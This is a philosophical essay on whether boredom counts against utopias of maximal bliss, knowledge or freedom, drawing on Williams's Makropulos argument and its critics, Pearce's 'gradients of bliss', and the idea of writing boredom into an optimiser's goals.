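# Whether boredom is a useful check on utopias of maximal freedom, knowledge or bliss

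## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The argument from boredom is an objection to any view on which one good, such as freedom, knowledge or bliss, outranks everything else, so that the best world is the one with the most of it. The objection is that such a world would be intolerably dull, and that this counts against the view. The best-known related argument in philosophy is about immortality. Bernard Williams held that an endless human life would have to become boring.

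A newer proposal, which puts the objection to practical use, is that anyone who specifies the goal of a very powerful optimiser (a system that steers the world towards whatever goal it has) should include an aversion to boredom. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) put boredom on a short list of human qualities with sympathy and consciousness, and wrote that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future. He also called making such lists a fool's errand.

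Suppose a civilisation has examined every hour a person could live and found the best one. Everybody there repeats that hour for ever. Nobody is ill or coerced, and nobody wants to stop. Yudkowsky's essay describes a similar case, in which aliens all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, over and over, while machines without minds do the tedious work of looking for a better one. He reasons that a creature with no built-in taste for novelty will usually do better by repeating the best thing it knows than by trying something else. If a history is worth the sum of its hours, and an hour counts the same whatever came before it, no history of a given length can be worth more than the best hour repeated.

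What, if anything, is wrong with this world? The usual complaints about bad societies don't apply to it. Perhaps the description is psychologically impossible, because real people would be desperately bored within weeks. Perhaps the inhabitants lack something but are unable to miss it. Or perhaps nothing is wrong, and the world makes readers uncomfortable only because humans get restless.

### Values, utopias and specifications

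A *terminal value* is something a person values for its own sake, and an *instrumental value* is something a person values for what it brings about. Novelty can be either. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Early on it puts a lot of effort into searching for better ways to make them, so it encounters many new things. As the search yields less, it searches less, and eventually it repeats the most efficient method it has found. Novelty was instrumental for the machine, so it had no reason to seek more once novelty stopped helping it make paperclips, whereas a person who values novelty for its own sake would still have a reason.

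People disagree about whether they value things like diversity and creativity for their own sake or as a means to something else. In the discussion under *Utopic Nightmares*, an online essay about a future whose inhabitants have edited boredom out of their minds, one side suggests that diversity is mostly a proxy for the things people really care about. A reader on the other side counts creativity among his terminal values and regards life in a steady state as morally equivalent to death. The two sides could agree on every fact about that future and still disagree about how good it would be.

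A *utopian value system*, as the term will serve here, is a set of terminal values with one or very few members, to be realised as fully as possible. Three plain examples:

- A system for bliss ranks worlds by how much pleasure they contain. Its most direct means is *wireheading*, the production of pleasure by direct control of the brain or reward signal, without the activities that normally cause it.
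- A system for knowledge might rank worlds by how many truths somebody in them understands. A world in which no worthwhile question remained open would be at or near the top.
- A system for freedom might rank worlds by how many different futures each person could still bring about. It is indifferent to which of them the person picks.

Of the three utopias, only maximal bliss leads directly to the same hour being repeated. A world of complete knowledge could be dull because the work is finished, and a world of complete freedom could be dull because nothing in it offers any resistance.

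The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about life after technology has solved every practical problem, takes at least the first system seriously. In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he says that raw pleasure might ultimately be the most important single thing, and that people who dismiss it might change their minds if they could sample it. He then adds other goods one at a time. The first is what he calls experience texture, which makes the pleasure a pleasure in beauty or in understanding something. The next is artificial purpose, like the one a golfer takes on by agreeing to move the ball only with a club. Each addition makes the picture more attractive to most people but makes the value system less utopian in the sense just defined.

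A *value specification* is an explicit statement of what counts as good, exact enough for an optimiser to act on. "Pleasure is good" states a value, but a specification would also have to settle whose pleasure counts, how to measure it and how to add it up over time. People can live decently with vague values because they notice when a result looks wrong and correct for it. An optimiser has only the specification to go on, so the proposal to include boredom matters more for optimisers than for, say, a political party.

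### Being bored and being boring

*Felt boredom* is the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged but not being engaged. *It's like your days are empty and yet there's life all around*, a study of boredom during and after homelessness, quotes a definition from the psychological literature with the same two parts, "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". In *Really Boring Art*, Elpidorou and Gibson (2022) describe a bored person as someone who is dissatisfied, finds the situation meaningless, has trouble paying attention and wants to be doing something else. They treat the state as short-lived and tied to a situation, like the boredom of waiting for a late bus, and distinguish it from depression and metaphysical despair.

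*Objective boringness* is the supposed property of meriting boredom, which a life or world could have whether or not anyone in it feels bored. Similarly, thin ice merits caution even from a skater who feels none.

Two examples show that feeling bored and being boring can occur separately. In the first, a man plays one level of one video game every day. He learned everything he could from it years ago, and he enjoys it exactly as much as he did at the start. He feels no boredom, yet many onlookers would call his life boring. Fok (2026) retells the second example, from the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, in *Boredom*. A graduate student who is bored with her dissertation spends hours on inane chat groups, though she knows they waste her time. She is acutely bored by work she has chosen and thinks worth doing.

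Some cases fall in between. Levine (2023), in *Boredom at the border of philosophy*, recounts one from Martin Heidegger, in which a man spends a pleasant evening in company and time passes at its normal pace. He goes home satisfied, glances at the work he left, and only then concludes that he was bored. He could have felt bored without noticing it (Levine cites the view that a person can be bored without realising it), or he could equally have felt no boredom at the time and judged the evening boring only later.

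The property is "supposed" because its existence is in dispute. Fok doubts that being boring is an objective quality. She argues that for any dull situation, one can imagine the same situation without the boredom. One patient in a waiting room is in agony while the next is happily lost in thought, and people who would hate an assembly line do jigsaw puzzles for fun. Her examples show that the features of a situation do not guarantee boredom, but they leave open whether boredom would be a fitting response, which is what a defender of objective boringness needs to claim. IAI's *The Art of Boredom* offers a position between the two. When musicians come to regard a way of playing as boring, their verdict can become a norm that governs how others play, and *The Art of Boredom* holds that it is then a mistake to call the verdict merely subjective. But such a norm would still be local to the people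 who share it, and it is not obvious that it could be used to condemn a distant civilisation.

Bostrom treats the property as real enough to discuss. In passages from *Deep Utopia* reproduced by steve.blog (2024), he uses the opposite term, "objective interestingness", and expects it to peak around the development of machine superintelligence. He is describing a period of history rather than anyone's mood. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* relies on the same distinction in its reading of the book. People with safe wireheading need never feel bored or purposeless, so the remaining worry is that they will feel happy and their feelings will be "objectively wrong and contemptible".

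Felt boredom is easy to confuse with fatigue, apathy and satiety. Fatigue is a response to effort, but a person can be bored without having made any. An apathetic person no longer wants to be engaged, whereas a bored person badly wants to be. Satiety is the state of having fully satisfied a desire, and it can lead to contentment as easily as to boredom.

In practice the states mix. *More Effort, Less Fatigue* reports an experiment in which some participants manipulated four-digit numbers in their heads and others passively watched strings of numbers. The watchers reported less effort and more fatigue. An observer can find the states even harder to tell apart. According to *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, one pair of researchers suggested that piglets in bare pens were bored, and a later paper with the same lead author described the same piglets as apathetic,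 based largely on the same behaviour. An observer who reports that nobody seems bored in the civilisation of the repeated hour has the same problem, since people who had given up wanting anything would not seem bored either.

### Three things a "check" might be

The word "check" covers three different claims about boredom and utopia.

Taken as a *prediction*, the claim is that people who lived in the utopia would be bored and would suffer from it. Facts about minds would settle whether this is true. Its strength as an objection depends on the value system. It is oddly weak against a system for bliss, because misery from boredom already counts as a loss in that system. A true prediction would show that the repeated hour fails to maximise bliss, but not that maximising bliss is the wrong goal. In a system for knowledge or freedom, suffering doesn't count at all, so a true prediction would reveal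 a harm that the system leaves out.

The second claim treats boredom as *evidence* that something worth having is missing. Levine reports a comparison with pain, in which boredom alerts a person to an experience that is not worthwhile much as pain alerts them to damage. *The bright side of boredom* likewise treats boredom as a signal that a person's present activity isn't the one they want, which also moves them to look for another. The bored person need not live in the utopia, since a reader's recoil from a description of the repeated hour also counts as evidence.

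How useful boredom is as a check on utopias depends on what causes it. *On the Function of Boredom* proposes that boredom encourages people to switch to a different goal, whether that goal is pleasant or unpleasant. It can prompt a driver on a long road to look closely at a dead animal, or a gambler to raise the stakes. If that is correct, boredom may be decent evidence that something is wrong with the present activity but poor evidence about what would be better.

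On the third reading, boredom is a *component*. Variety is itself part of what is good, so a world without it is worse for that reason alone, however its inhabitants feel. The attitude behind this claim is a *variety preference*, a terminal value placed on new or different experiences regardless of how pleasant they are. Yudkowsky holds a view like this, on which humans now want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, whatever evolutionary purpose the desire first served. Of the three claims, only this one directly adds an item to a value specification. The item also needs a *sameness measure*, a rule for deciding when two experiences count as repetitions of each other. Yudkowsky's example is a game level whose pixels change colour slightly on each round, which most people would still call the same level.

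Any of these can hold while the others fail. For example, the inhabitants of the repeated hour might become wretched because a drive to explore, inherited from ancestors who had to find food, persists where there is nothing to find. The prediction would then be true, but their misery would not be a sign of a missing good, just as an itch in a phantom limb is not a sign of an insect. A drug that stopped the misery might leave them with nothing to regret.

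If these people cannot feel bored, the prediction is false, but a variety preference is unaffected because it never depended on anyone feeling bored. The evidential claim could still hold too. A visitor who smells smoke in a house can be right even if the residents have lost their sense of smell. Similarly, a reader whose capacity for boredom works properly could be right about a world where nobody gets bored.

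Boredom could also be good evidence that something other than variety is missing. Perhaps the repeated hour lacks friendship, or contact with anything real, and people get bored when they are cut off from such things. Then the remedy would be a friend, and the same friend on the same walk every morning might be enough. Burley (2008), in *Immortality and boredom*, quotes Christine Overall's speculation that an immortal dog could probably be happy to wake every day for eternity to breakfast and a walk. He doubts that a human being could, on reflection, consider an endless round of pleasures a desirable way to live, but that doubt is about the value of the life and would stand even if the human being enjoyed it as much as the dog. It could also be that variety is valuable but boredom is a bad measure of it. Fok is hardly ever bored by crochet, which she calls extremely repetitive, while the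 graduate student cannot bear a dissertation that presumably taught her something new each week.

The three claims are easy to confuse. *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, a short essay on the far future, makes a prediction when it warns that the end of suffering may leave a vacuum in which boredom festers. To show what is at stake, it then scores each life as a weighted sum of pleasure and meaning. A life much like the present one scores 0.58, and a life in a nearly painless future, with pleasure at 0.95 and meaning at 0.05, scores 0.41. The loss comes entirely from the term for meaning, which the essay assumes is part of the good. Boredom does not appear in the formula, so the score would be the same if nobody in that future were ever bored.

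## The argument that an endless good life becomes intolerable

Philosophers predicted boredom in perfect worlds long before anyone thought of writing an aversion to boredom into a value specification. Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German pessimist, derived the prediction from a theory of desire in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818). He held that wanting something means lacking it, and that lacking it hurts. Getting it stops the pain until a new want arises, and if none does, boredom follows. He compared life to a pendulum swinging between pain and boredom, and remarked that people who had put every torment into hell had only boredom left for heaven. In a later essay he imagined a land where everything grows by itself and pigeons fly about already roasted. He expected the inhabitants to die of boredom, hang themselves or murder one another.

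The theory is too strong. It treats satisfaction as only the end of a lack, but a pianist who wanted to play is usually happiest while she is playing. It also implies that most contented people would become bored within a day. The modern argument depends only on the weaker claim that a person who lives long enough will exhaust everything they are able to care about.

### Elina Makropulos

Bernard Williams made that argument in *The Makropulos Case*, a lecture he published in 1973 and named after a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, is a celebrated singer whose father, court physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tried out an elixir of life on her. In Williams's telling, she is 342 and has been 42 for three hundred years. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, note that in the play she is 337 and looks thirty-odd. She has become bored,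 cold and indifferent, and says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses another dose, which would give her three hundred more years, and dies.

Williams's diagnosis is that everything that could happen to a woman of her character, and make sense to her, had already happened. He thinks that having a human character at all is almost enough to cause this, and he doesn't attribute it to bad luck or a gloomy temperament.

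The diagnosis rests on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire assumes that the person will be alive, while a *categorical desire* does not, and so can give her a reason to go on living. A patient may want pain relief for as long as she lives and still want her life to end soon, so her desire for pain relief gives her no reason to stay alive. A desire to bring up her child might give her one. Williams's test case is someone who rationally considers suicide and decides against it. The desire that decided the matter can't have assumed he would be alive later, since that was what he was deciding. Williams thinks that most people have a network of projects and don't need a single grand one. Their lives would lose meaning only if they lost all or most of these projects. He doubts that a bare wish to stay alive could give someone a reason to live, because a person who is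 already asking why she should go on needs something to go on for.

He also sets two conditions on a future that a person could have reason to want for herself. She must be the one who lives it, and it must offer at least some hope for her present aims. The news that somebody will be very happy in the year 3000 gives her nothing to look forward to unless she is that person. Even then, it may give her little if she will no longer care about anything she cares about now.

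### The argument in steps

Williams did not number his premises, and his readers disagree about them. One reasonable reconstruction is:

1. A person has reason to go on living only while she has some categorical desire.
2. Her character limits which categorical desires she can have, and a fixed character leaves room for only a finite number.
3. Each of them runs out in a finite time, because she satisfies it or stops caring.
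4. So in an endless life a person of fixed character reaches a point after which she has no reason to go on. (From 1, 2 and 3)
5. Anyone who lives on past that point is permanently and intolerably bored.
6. If her character changes enough to supply new categorical desires for ever, the later person either is not her or has aims that do not answer to her present ones.
7. She has reason to want a future only if she will live it and it answers to her present aims.
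8. So she has no reason to want an endless life in which her character changes that much. (From 6 and 7)
9. In an endless life her character either stays fixed or changes that much.
10. So she has no reason to want an endless life. (From 4, 5, 8 and 9)

Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, describes the longevity dilemma facing anyone who lives forever. A person who stays recognisably herself eventually uses up what can matter to her. If she changes enough to avoid this, she has no reason now to want the future she would get.

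Williams meant the conclusion to hold for every human being, so a single possible person who could live for ever and still find life worthwhile would refute it. Most of his critics have tried to describe such a person.

### Whether a fixed character runs out

In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), John Martin Fischer distinguished pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can do it may never want to climb it again. Good food, music, sex and prayer seem to be repeatable if she spaces them out. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin describe an endless life of comfortable health, with some fine meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month. They concede that it lacks love, friendship and achievement. They claim only that the person living it would have some reason to prefer the next month to death.

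They also quote Corliss Lamont, who wrote in 1965 that he had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. This shows that repetition need not be boring, but Williams could accept that. Thirst is clearly a conditional desire, and nobody stays alive to drink water. Music is a harder case for him, because a person might well want to live to hear more of it.

In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman (2016) answers that boredom responds to a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure. Gorman argues that a person can care about only a limited number of a thing's features, and can engage with them in only a limited number of ways, such as working out how to deal with them, remembering them or judging them. Once she has exhausted these, the thing no longer interests her, even if it is as good as ever. After seeing her favourite film hundreds of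 times, she may still think it is a masterpiece, but she gets nothing new out of it.

Gorman can also answer Timothy Chappell, who asked whether climbing the same mountain twice, by the same route and in the same weather, counts as repetition. For Gorman, it does if the climber has already used up everything the second climb offers her. Another climber might find plenty in it. The drawback of this answer is that nobody can tell whether an activity is repetitive without knowing a good deal about the person doing it.

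Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that the whole argument depends on a misleading picture, in which projects are books in a large but finite library and an immortal eventually reads them all. They question why the library should be finite, since new diseases appear as doctors cure the old ones, and people keep writing novels. They add that it would be bizarre for someone to say that she had had many friends and had got what there was to get out of them. The philosopher Shelly Kagan had already given a reply of sorts in *Death* (2012). He thinks that after a million years of mathematics, a person could meet a problem she had never solved and say "so what?"

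Kagan's mathematician loses interest in mathematical problems before she runs out of them, and two later defenders of Williams develop this point. *Should I Choose to Never Die?* describes a library in which the immortal cannot relate to any of the books, however many there are. In Gorman's version, each person has her own library, and who she is and what she has already done determine what she can take up next as a real interest. She can't widen that range by deciding to be interested in something because she needs an interest. That would be like a traveller's "interest" in finding her seat on a plane to London, which helps her get there but doesn't give her a reason to live.

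I think this reply does save the premise from the list of new novels and new diseases, at a price.

The argument depends on the psychological claim that every human character allows only a finite number of real interests, and the only evidence given for this claim is the example of a fictional singer.

Gorman also doubts the claim, and offers desires that might never run out. One is the desire to paint one's best picture yet, which remains after it is satisfied because a better picture is always possible. But a mind with a fixed capacity for telling pictures apart can rank only finitely many grades of quality. A painter could keep making noticeable improvements forever only if her powers kept growing, and her character might change as they did. Gorman's other example, the desire to do one good deed a day, avoids this difficulty because the variety comes from other people and their changing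 needs.

Forgetting could also relieve the boredom. After a thousand years away from the piano, a person might learn it again with fresh enthusiasm. Gorman replies that people may remember exactly the things that mattered most to them. An intelligent immortal would also realise that she had probably mastered and abandoned each new passion before. Some people would find that too futile to bear, though others might not mind.

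Jeremy Wisnewski accepted that a person could run out of categorical desires but argued that they could come back. His immortal wants to be the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. After nearly a million years he succeeds and sinks into boredom. A few hundred years later somebody invents a new instrument, and the desire revives. Burley objects that the victory would be hollow. A basketball player who is an inch taller than his rivals can be proud of being top scorer, but Gulliver can't take much satisfaction in outrunning Lilliputians, and an immortal competing with mortals is more like Gulliver. This objection depends on the musician competing with mortals, so it wouldn't apply if everybody were immortal or if he simply loved learning instruments. Gorman makes the deeper criticism that the new instruments would have to be interestingly different from the old ones, and a trumpet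 with a slightly longer bell probably wouldn't be different enough.

### Which boredom, and which immortality

Williams demanded that an endless life contain something to make boredom "unthinkable". Fischer found this unfair, since nobody asks it of a mortal life. Hunter Steele had made a similar complaint in 1976. He thought a reasonably happy man would accept endless life at once if he would be bored for no larger a share of the time than he is now.

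The complaint that Williams holds immortals to a higher standard than mortals assumes that their boredom would be intermittent. On Williams's view, it would be permanent once it began. If a person runs out of categorical desires after 1,000 years, she spends half of a 2,000-year life bored, and 99 per cent of a 100,000-year life. The share approaches 100 per cent as the life gets longer. Williams can therefore apply the ordinary standard to immortals and still predict that they will fail it.

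The state Williams has in mind must therefore differ from ordinary boredom. Wisnewski defined it as having no categorical desires left. Gorman shows that this can't be right with Stephen Finlay's example of an eternally sleeping beauty, who has never formed any categorical desires but isn't bored. Gorman instead treats the state as an emotional reaction to having nothing left to care about, and calls it insurmountable overall boredom. "Overall" means that it covers everything, unlike a collector's boredom with coins. It is insurmountable because the person is right that nothing remains to care about, whereas a child bored on a wet Sunday is mistaken. This fits Williams's description of the boredom as close to a perception.

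Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa, in *Immortality Without Boredom* (2009), reach a different conclusion by looking at how people actually get bored. They distinguish situational boredom, a response to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, which pervades a person's life. They argue that Williams gives no persuasive reason why an immortal with unchanging categorical desires would have to suffer from habitual boredom. Their objection is strongest against the claim that exhausting one's desires causes permanent felt boredom. It leaves open the separate step in the argument about whether a person who had exhausted her desires would have any reason to go on.

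Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin discuss another kind of boredom, motivation-boredom, in which a person still cares about her projects but can't get herself to start because there will always be time later. They find this worry in Todd May and Martha Nussbaum, who both think that awareness of limited time gives human activities much of their intensity. They reply that it depends on the kind of immortality. A *medical immortal* does not age or fall ill but can still die in an accident. The researcher Steven Austad put the average lifespan of such people at 5,775 years. At a constant yearly risk, about 18 per cent of them would live past 10,000, but none could count on it. Only a *true immortal*, who cannot die of anything, has unlimited time. Even she has deadlines, because the pyramids are crumbling and a father who wants to see his daughter's first steps can't put it off for a century.

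This seems right about procrastination, but it doesn't help with running out of things to care about. A medical immortal who would run out after 1,000 years still has about an 84 per cent chance of living that long.

### If the person changes

Aaron Smuts took Williams to require that an immortal keep exactly the desires she has now, and called this far too demanding. Many people already live with a changing set of overlapping desires, and they look forward to next year without difficulty. Suppose a woman loses a random tenth of her present aims every decade and picks up new ones. After ten years she will have 90 per cent of her present aims, after a century about 35 per cent, and after five centuries about half of one per cent. The change is gradual, but this leaves open whether she has reason today to want the life she will be leading in five hundred years.

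On a strict reading of Williams's second condition, a person whose character will gradually change has little or no reason now to want her distant future life. But Williams himself weakened that reading in a later essay, *Persons, Character and Morality*, where he allowed that a future beyond the horizon of a person's present interest might interest her again if someone filled in the changes leading to it. A gradually changing life provides those steps. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also doubt that being the same person requires a stable set of categorical desires. The dilemma is weakest here because it works only if every change of character is either too small to supply new interests or too large to want.

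Gorman tries to repair Williams's argument by reading his conditions differently. On this reading, the immortal can acquire new aims, but the path she has taken so far limits which ones she can acquire without feeling alienated from them. An immortal who changes then faces the same problem as one who does not, because both draw on a finite stock of aims. The repair makes the argument simpler, but the argument then depends entirely on the psychological claim that Gorman goes on to question.

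Even a steady supply of new aims might not be enough. *Should I Choose to Never Die?* illustrates this worry with Spike Jonze's film *Her*, in which a lonely man learns that the operating system he loves is also in love with 641 other people. He has not lost any of her attention, but their relationship now seems to mean less in her life than it does in his. An immortal who committed herself wholeheartedly to 641 partners one after another might come to see each commitment in a similar way. Her life may also leave nothing out, and then it could not stand for something in the way that a more selective mortal life can. The article also gives a good reply, that a relationship can matter as much as anything does at the time, however small a part of the whole life it takes up. An immortal might also devote herself for ever to an aim with no end point, such as promoting justice, and her life would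 then stand for that aim more than any mortal's could.

Behrendt points to the opposite danger, that a person's character might stay fixed while her experiences keep changing. Williams briefly considers such a person and says that she would have to become detached from her experiences. Behrendt compares her to the old curmudgeon who sees decline everywhere, from bad grammar to the closure of local shops. The curmudgeon withdraws because she still cares about things that the world is discarding, whereas Makropulos withdraws because she has stopped caring. Both end up seeing nothing worth doing in the future. A constant supply of new experiences therefore won't solve the problem unless people can change along with them.

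### Betting on being an exception

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Connie Rosati's suggestion that whether a long life would go badly is contingent. Some people find almost everything interesting, others are content with very little, and a few have narrow interests and are easily bored. If she is right, Williams wrongly generalized from some people to everyone. Tsuruta, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, also concludes that an immortal life can be desirable.

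Gorman accepts that there may be exceptions but holds that nobody has good reason to bet on being one. Larry Temkin reports that the philosopher Frances Kamm never tires of art museums and that Derek Parfit never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro*, but such evidence covers only a few decades and reveals little about the ten-thousandth year. Gorman gives a worthwhile mortal life a value of 100, an endless engaged life a value of plus infinity and an endless bored life a value of minus infinity. If *p* is the chance of staying engaged, the expected value of taking the elixir is *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × (−∞), which is undefined for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Standard decision theory therefore gives no guidance, even to someone who is 99 per cent sure of staying engaged, and Gorman recommends great caution.

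*Should I Choose to Never Die?* reaches a similar conclusion from Williams's demand that boredom be "unthinkable". On its reading, a person should give up her mortality only if she can't seriously imagine becoming bored, in the way that most people can't seriously imagine committing murder. The demand is then a rule for making an irreversible choice, and it doesn't imply that boredom is inevitable.

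Both arguments depend on there being no way out, but Makropulos had one. If the elixir comes in doses of three hundred years, the worst outcome of each dose is three hundred bad years, a terrible but finite risk that people can weigh against the good years. And if mortals can't know that they would stay interested for ever, they also can't know that they wouldn't. Burley reached roughly this conclusion in a second article, *Immortality and Meaning* (2009). He proposed that neither side has firm grounds for its claims, and he suspected that the debate did not yet make clear conceptual sense.

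### From an endless life to a perfect world

A perfect world need not contain any immortals. Williams's argument does not imply that its people would be bored if they lived for ninety years, in good health and with every opportunity, and then died. He thought that death is usually an evil for people as they are, because it tends to come too early, while they still have categorical desires, so if anything his view supports giving them more time.

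Ninety years might still be long enough for people to run out of interests, for two reasons. The first is that they might get through them faster. Suppose a person's character leaves room for two hundred absorbing projects. At five years each, they would take a thousand years, so a ninety-year life would leave most of them untouched. If machines cut each project to a month, all two hundred would take less than seventeen years. Whether people run out depends on how fast they use up their interests relative to how long they live, and a world that removes every obstacle may raise that speed a great deal.

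The other reason is that a perfect world would offer less to do. The critics' most convincing examples of inexhaustible projects are curing diseases, promoting justice and doing a good deed every day, all of which need something to be wrong. *Should I Choose to Never Die?* concedes in a footnote that promoting justice requires injustice to confront. An immortal in the present world might never run short of such work, but an inhabitant of a perfect one would have none of it. So the replies that work best against Williams's conclusion about immortality are the weakest when applied to utopia. Friendship, music and love would still be available there, since none of them depends on anyone being ill or badly treated.

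Gradual change matters even more. People in a perfect world might live for thousands of years and slowly turn into people with different interests, yet always have projects and look forward to the next decade. The argument can show at most that someone alive today has little self-interested reason to want to be there in five thousand years, because by then she would have become someone whose aims mean nothing to her now. This isn't an objection to the world itself, just as it isn't an objection to the next century that other people will be living in it.

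Williams's argument therefore applies most directly to a world where people live very long lives, keep their characters and cannot leave. It also applies to a much shorter life if that life is narrow enough. On Gorman's account, the people who repeat the best hour for ever would use up what it offered them within weeks, provided they remembered the earlier repetitions and still had minds like ours.

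## Whether boredom could simply be removed

If people with minds like ours would soon tire of repeating the same hour, the obvious way for a system to keep them in bliss is to alter their minds. A person in unbroken bliss is by definition not bored, so anyone who objects to her world has to explain what is wrong with it even though she will never complain.

Laboratory rats give a rough picture of a life without boredom. Experimenters have put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the philosopher David Pearce (1995) describes a wired rat pressing the lever for days on end, in preference to food, sleep and sex. It seems unable to get bored with the stimulation or build up a tolerance. The pressing shows how much the rat wants the next pulse, but the rat may enjoy the pulse less than that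 suggests. Still, we can suppose that it enjoys the pulse enormously, and that engineers could do the same for people.

### Uniform bliss and gradients of bliss

Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He doubts that better circumstances could do it, because feedback in the nervous system returns people to their usual mood, as happens with lottery winners and newly-weds. He thinks most people would be periodically bored, depressed or anxious even in a recreated Garden of Eden. Schopenhauer made much the same prediction about his land of roasted pigeons and took it as a reason for pessimism, whereas Pearce takes it as a reason to change the feedback.

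His early evidence is a drug called iproniazid, which doctors gave to tuberculosis patients at an American sanatorium in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many of the patients felt exceptionally happy, though most had not been depressed before, and they didn't need increasing doses. This suggests that a drug can lift mood for some time, but it doesn't show that one could produce lifelong bliss. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports his further argument that because some people are depressed all their lives, there is no obvious reason why others could not be happy all their lives. The same article cites a poll for a BBC series in which 72 per cent of people said they would refuse a legal drug that made them happy with no side effects. Yet 81 per cent wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth.

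Pearce regards living like the rat as a legitimate choice for those who want it, but only one of a great many, and he does not want everybody to make it. His own plan is for "gradients of bliss", in which people would always feel wonderful, but more so about some things than others. EA Forum's *David Pearce* says he wants these gradients to be sensitive to information, and contrasts them with indiscriminate bliss at full strength.

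Suppose that mood today runs from −10 to +10, and that the descendants Pearce imagines live between +60 and +80. A woman among them who has walked the same coastal path every morning for years might drop from +75 to +65, notice the difference and take up the cello. The drop would do roughly what boredom does for people now, although she would never have felt bad.

A strict maximiser could not accept this, because every moment at 65 falls 15 short of what was possible. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) discusses what such a maximiser would want instead, a "utilitronium shockwave" that spreads outwards and converts matter and energy into whatever yields the most pleasure. On this argument, a classical utilitarian seems to have a duty to work towards the shockwave if it is technically feasible, even if it is centuries or millennia away. The bliss utopia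 that best fits this value system therefore has no gradients. Most people would find a version with gradients easier to accept, but it gives up some bliss to keep a substitute for boredom.

The substitute may not work as well as boredom, though. Elpidorou, in *The quiet alarm* (2015), describes boredom as an internal alarm equipped with a shock, whose unpleasantness gets people to move. A person at 65 might know that the cello would be better but stay on the path because 65 is very pleasant. Pearce answers that raising the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, makes people more eager to act and increases the number of things they find worth doing. Nobody can yet test whether this would hold for people who had never felt bad, because there are no such people to study.

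*Utopic Nightmares* goes further than Pearce's preferred design by editing out boredom. As an alternative, the essay proposes giving people direct control over when and how they feel bored. Boredom was useful in the environment where humans evolved, and it has helped to drive science. But the essay argues that boredom will have outlived its use once new technology adds less to human life than perfect pleasure would. People already manage their emotions by avoiding company that makes them miserable, so editing an emotion would only be a more thorough way of doing the same thing. A critic might say that full control would remove the unpredictability that makes life exciting. The essay replies that people could also edit their need for unpredictability.

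The problem is that this reply works against any psychological complaint. The essay next gives everyone the ideal genes and the best possible upbringing, which makes them all identical in body and mind. Its author admits to being horrified by this at first, but attributes the horror to habit, since an intelligent person from the past would also be horrified by the present. When a reader suggested that people enjoy having friends who are not clones of themselves, the author answered that one could produce the same happiness directly. By this reasoning, any preference that gets in the way of maximum happiness becomes a defect for engineers to fix, just as boredom did.

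A reader of *Against Against Boredom*, a reply to *Utopic Nightmares*, points out that people could be spared pain while staying sensitive to it, if they lived in a world where nothing painful happened. A similar, more modest alternative to removing boredom is to let people keep the capacity for it and give them plenty of interesting things. If Pearce is right about the feedback, they would still be bored occasionally, but that is a minor drawback if the capacity is worth having.

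### What the bored person perceives

Williams thought boredom was worth having. In *The Makropulos Case* he called it "almost perceptual" and said that it responds to the poverty of a person's relation to her environment. He granted that people sometimes get bored because they have not noticed enough, but added that they can also fail to get bored for the same reason, and that one could keep an immortal contented by stripping away his awareness of other times and other possibilities. On this view, deleting boredom makes a person less aware of her circumstances without improving them.

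Elpidorou illustrates a similar view with Edward Gibson, an American vaudeville performer of the 1920s who felt almost no pain. Twice a day he invited members of the audience to push 50 or 60 pins into him. He once burned himself on a hot stove and noticed only when he smelled his own skin. His life was no less dangerous than anyone else's, and arguably more so. Elpidorou argues that a person who could not be bored would be in a similar position. She could hear the same lecture over and over without getting bored, but he says some situations *should* bore us.

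But Gibson had a burn. A doctor could have found it without asking whether it hurt, and it would have been bad for him for reasons unrelated to pain. For the comparison to hold, the situation of the woman at the repeated lecture must also have something wrong with it that she could in principle discover without being bored by it. If the only thing wrong is that the lecture merits boredom, then Williams is assuming in his reply the objective boringness that boredom was supposed to reveal.

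Williams has some flexibility here because he writes about the poverty of a *relation*, which can be changed by editing the person. Rotten meat disgusts people but not vultures, and vultures aren't failing to perceive anything, because the meat doesn't harm them. Whether a person without boredom is more like Gibson or more like a vulture depends on how the engineers removed it.

Danckert and Elpidorou, in *In search of boredom* (2023), offer a theory that helps to separate the possibilities. They hold that people want to be mentally engaged to some degree, keep track of how engaged they are, and compare the two. Boredom signals that they have drifted out of a "Goldilocks zone" of engagement. Suppose that a man wants a level of engagement between 6 and 8 and his evening gives him 3. An engineer could stop him being bored in at least four ways:

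- change him or his evening so that his engagement really does rise to 7,
- lower what he wants to 3,
- disable the monitoring, so that he takes the 3 for a 7, or
- leave all this alone and block the unpleasant feeling.

Williams's reply is most convincing against disabling the monitor, because the man then has a false belief about his own evening. A friend could point out that he has hardly taken in anything anyone said. If the engineer only blocks the feeling, the man may still know that he is disengaged, but he has lost the feeling that used to make him do something about it. Lowering the desire resembles the apathy that people can mistake for contentment. The man sees his evening correctly and has no complaint about it, so an objector would have to say that he ought to want more.

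The reply is weakest when engagement really rises. If the edited man notices new details on every repetition, remembers them and thinks about them, his relation to the evening is no longer poor in any obvious way. A critic would need a further claim to say that he is missing something, such as that variety has value of its own.

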